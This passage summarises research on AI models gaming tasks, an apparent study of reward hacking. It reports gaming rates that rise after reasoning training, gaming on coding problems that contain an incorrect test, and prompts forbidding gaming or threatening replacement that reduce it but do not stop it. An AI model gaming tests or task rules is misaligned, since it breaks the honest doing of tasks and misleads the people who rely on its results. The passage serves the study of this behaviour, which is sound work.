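Training for reasoning seems to be part of the cause of gaming. The study compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on other tasks. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect, which varied between settings.

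Difficulty can also have the opposite effect from the one in the text games. Easy coding problems, but not hard ones, were among the settings with the most gaming. Each problem included one incorrect test, and to game the problem a model had to pass that test as well as all the correct ones. A model that can't solve the problem can't do this, whereas the shortcuts in the text games let a model avoid solving the task.

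In the text games, telling models to follow the rules reduced gaming, and explicitly forbidding gaming reduced it further, but neither eliminated it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models gamed less under that threat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that forbidding a particular exploit, or giving the model a way to give up, made gaming much less common but did not eliminate it.
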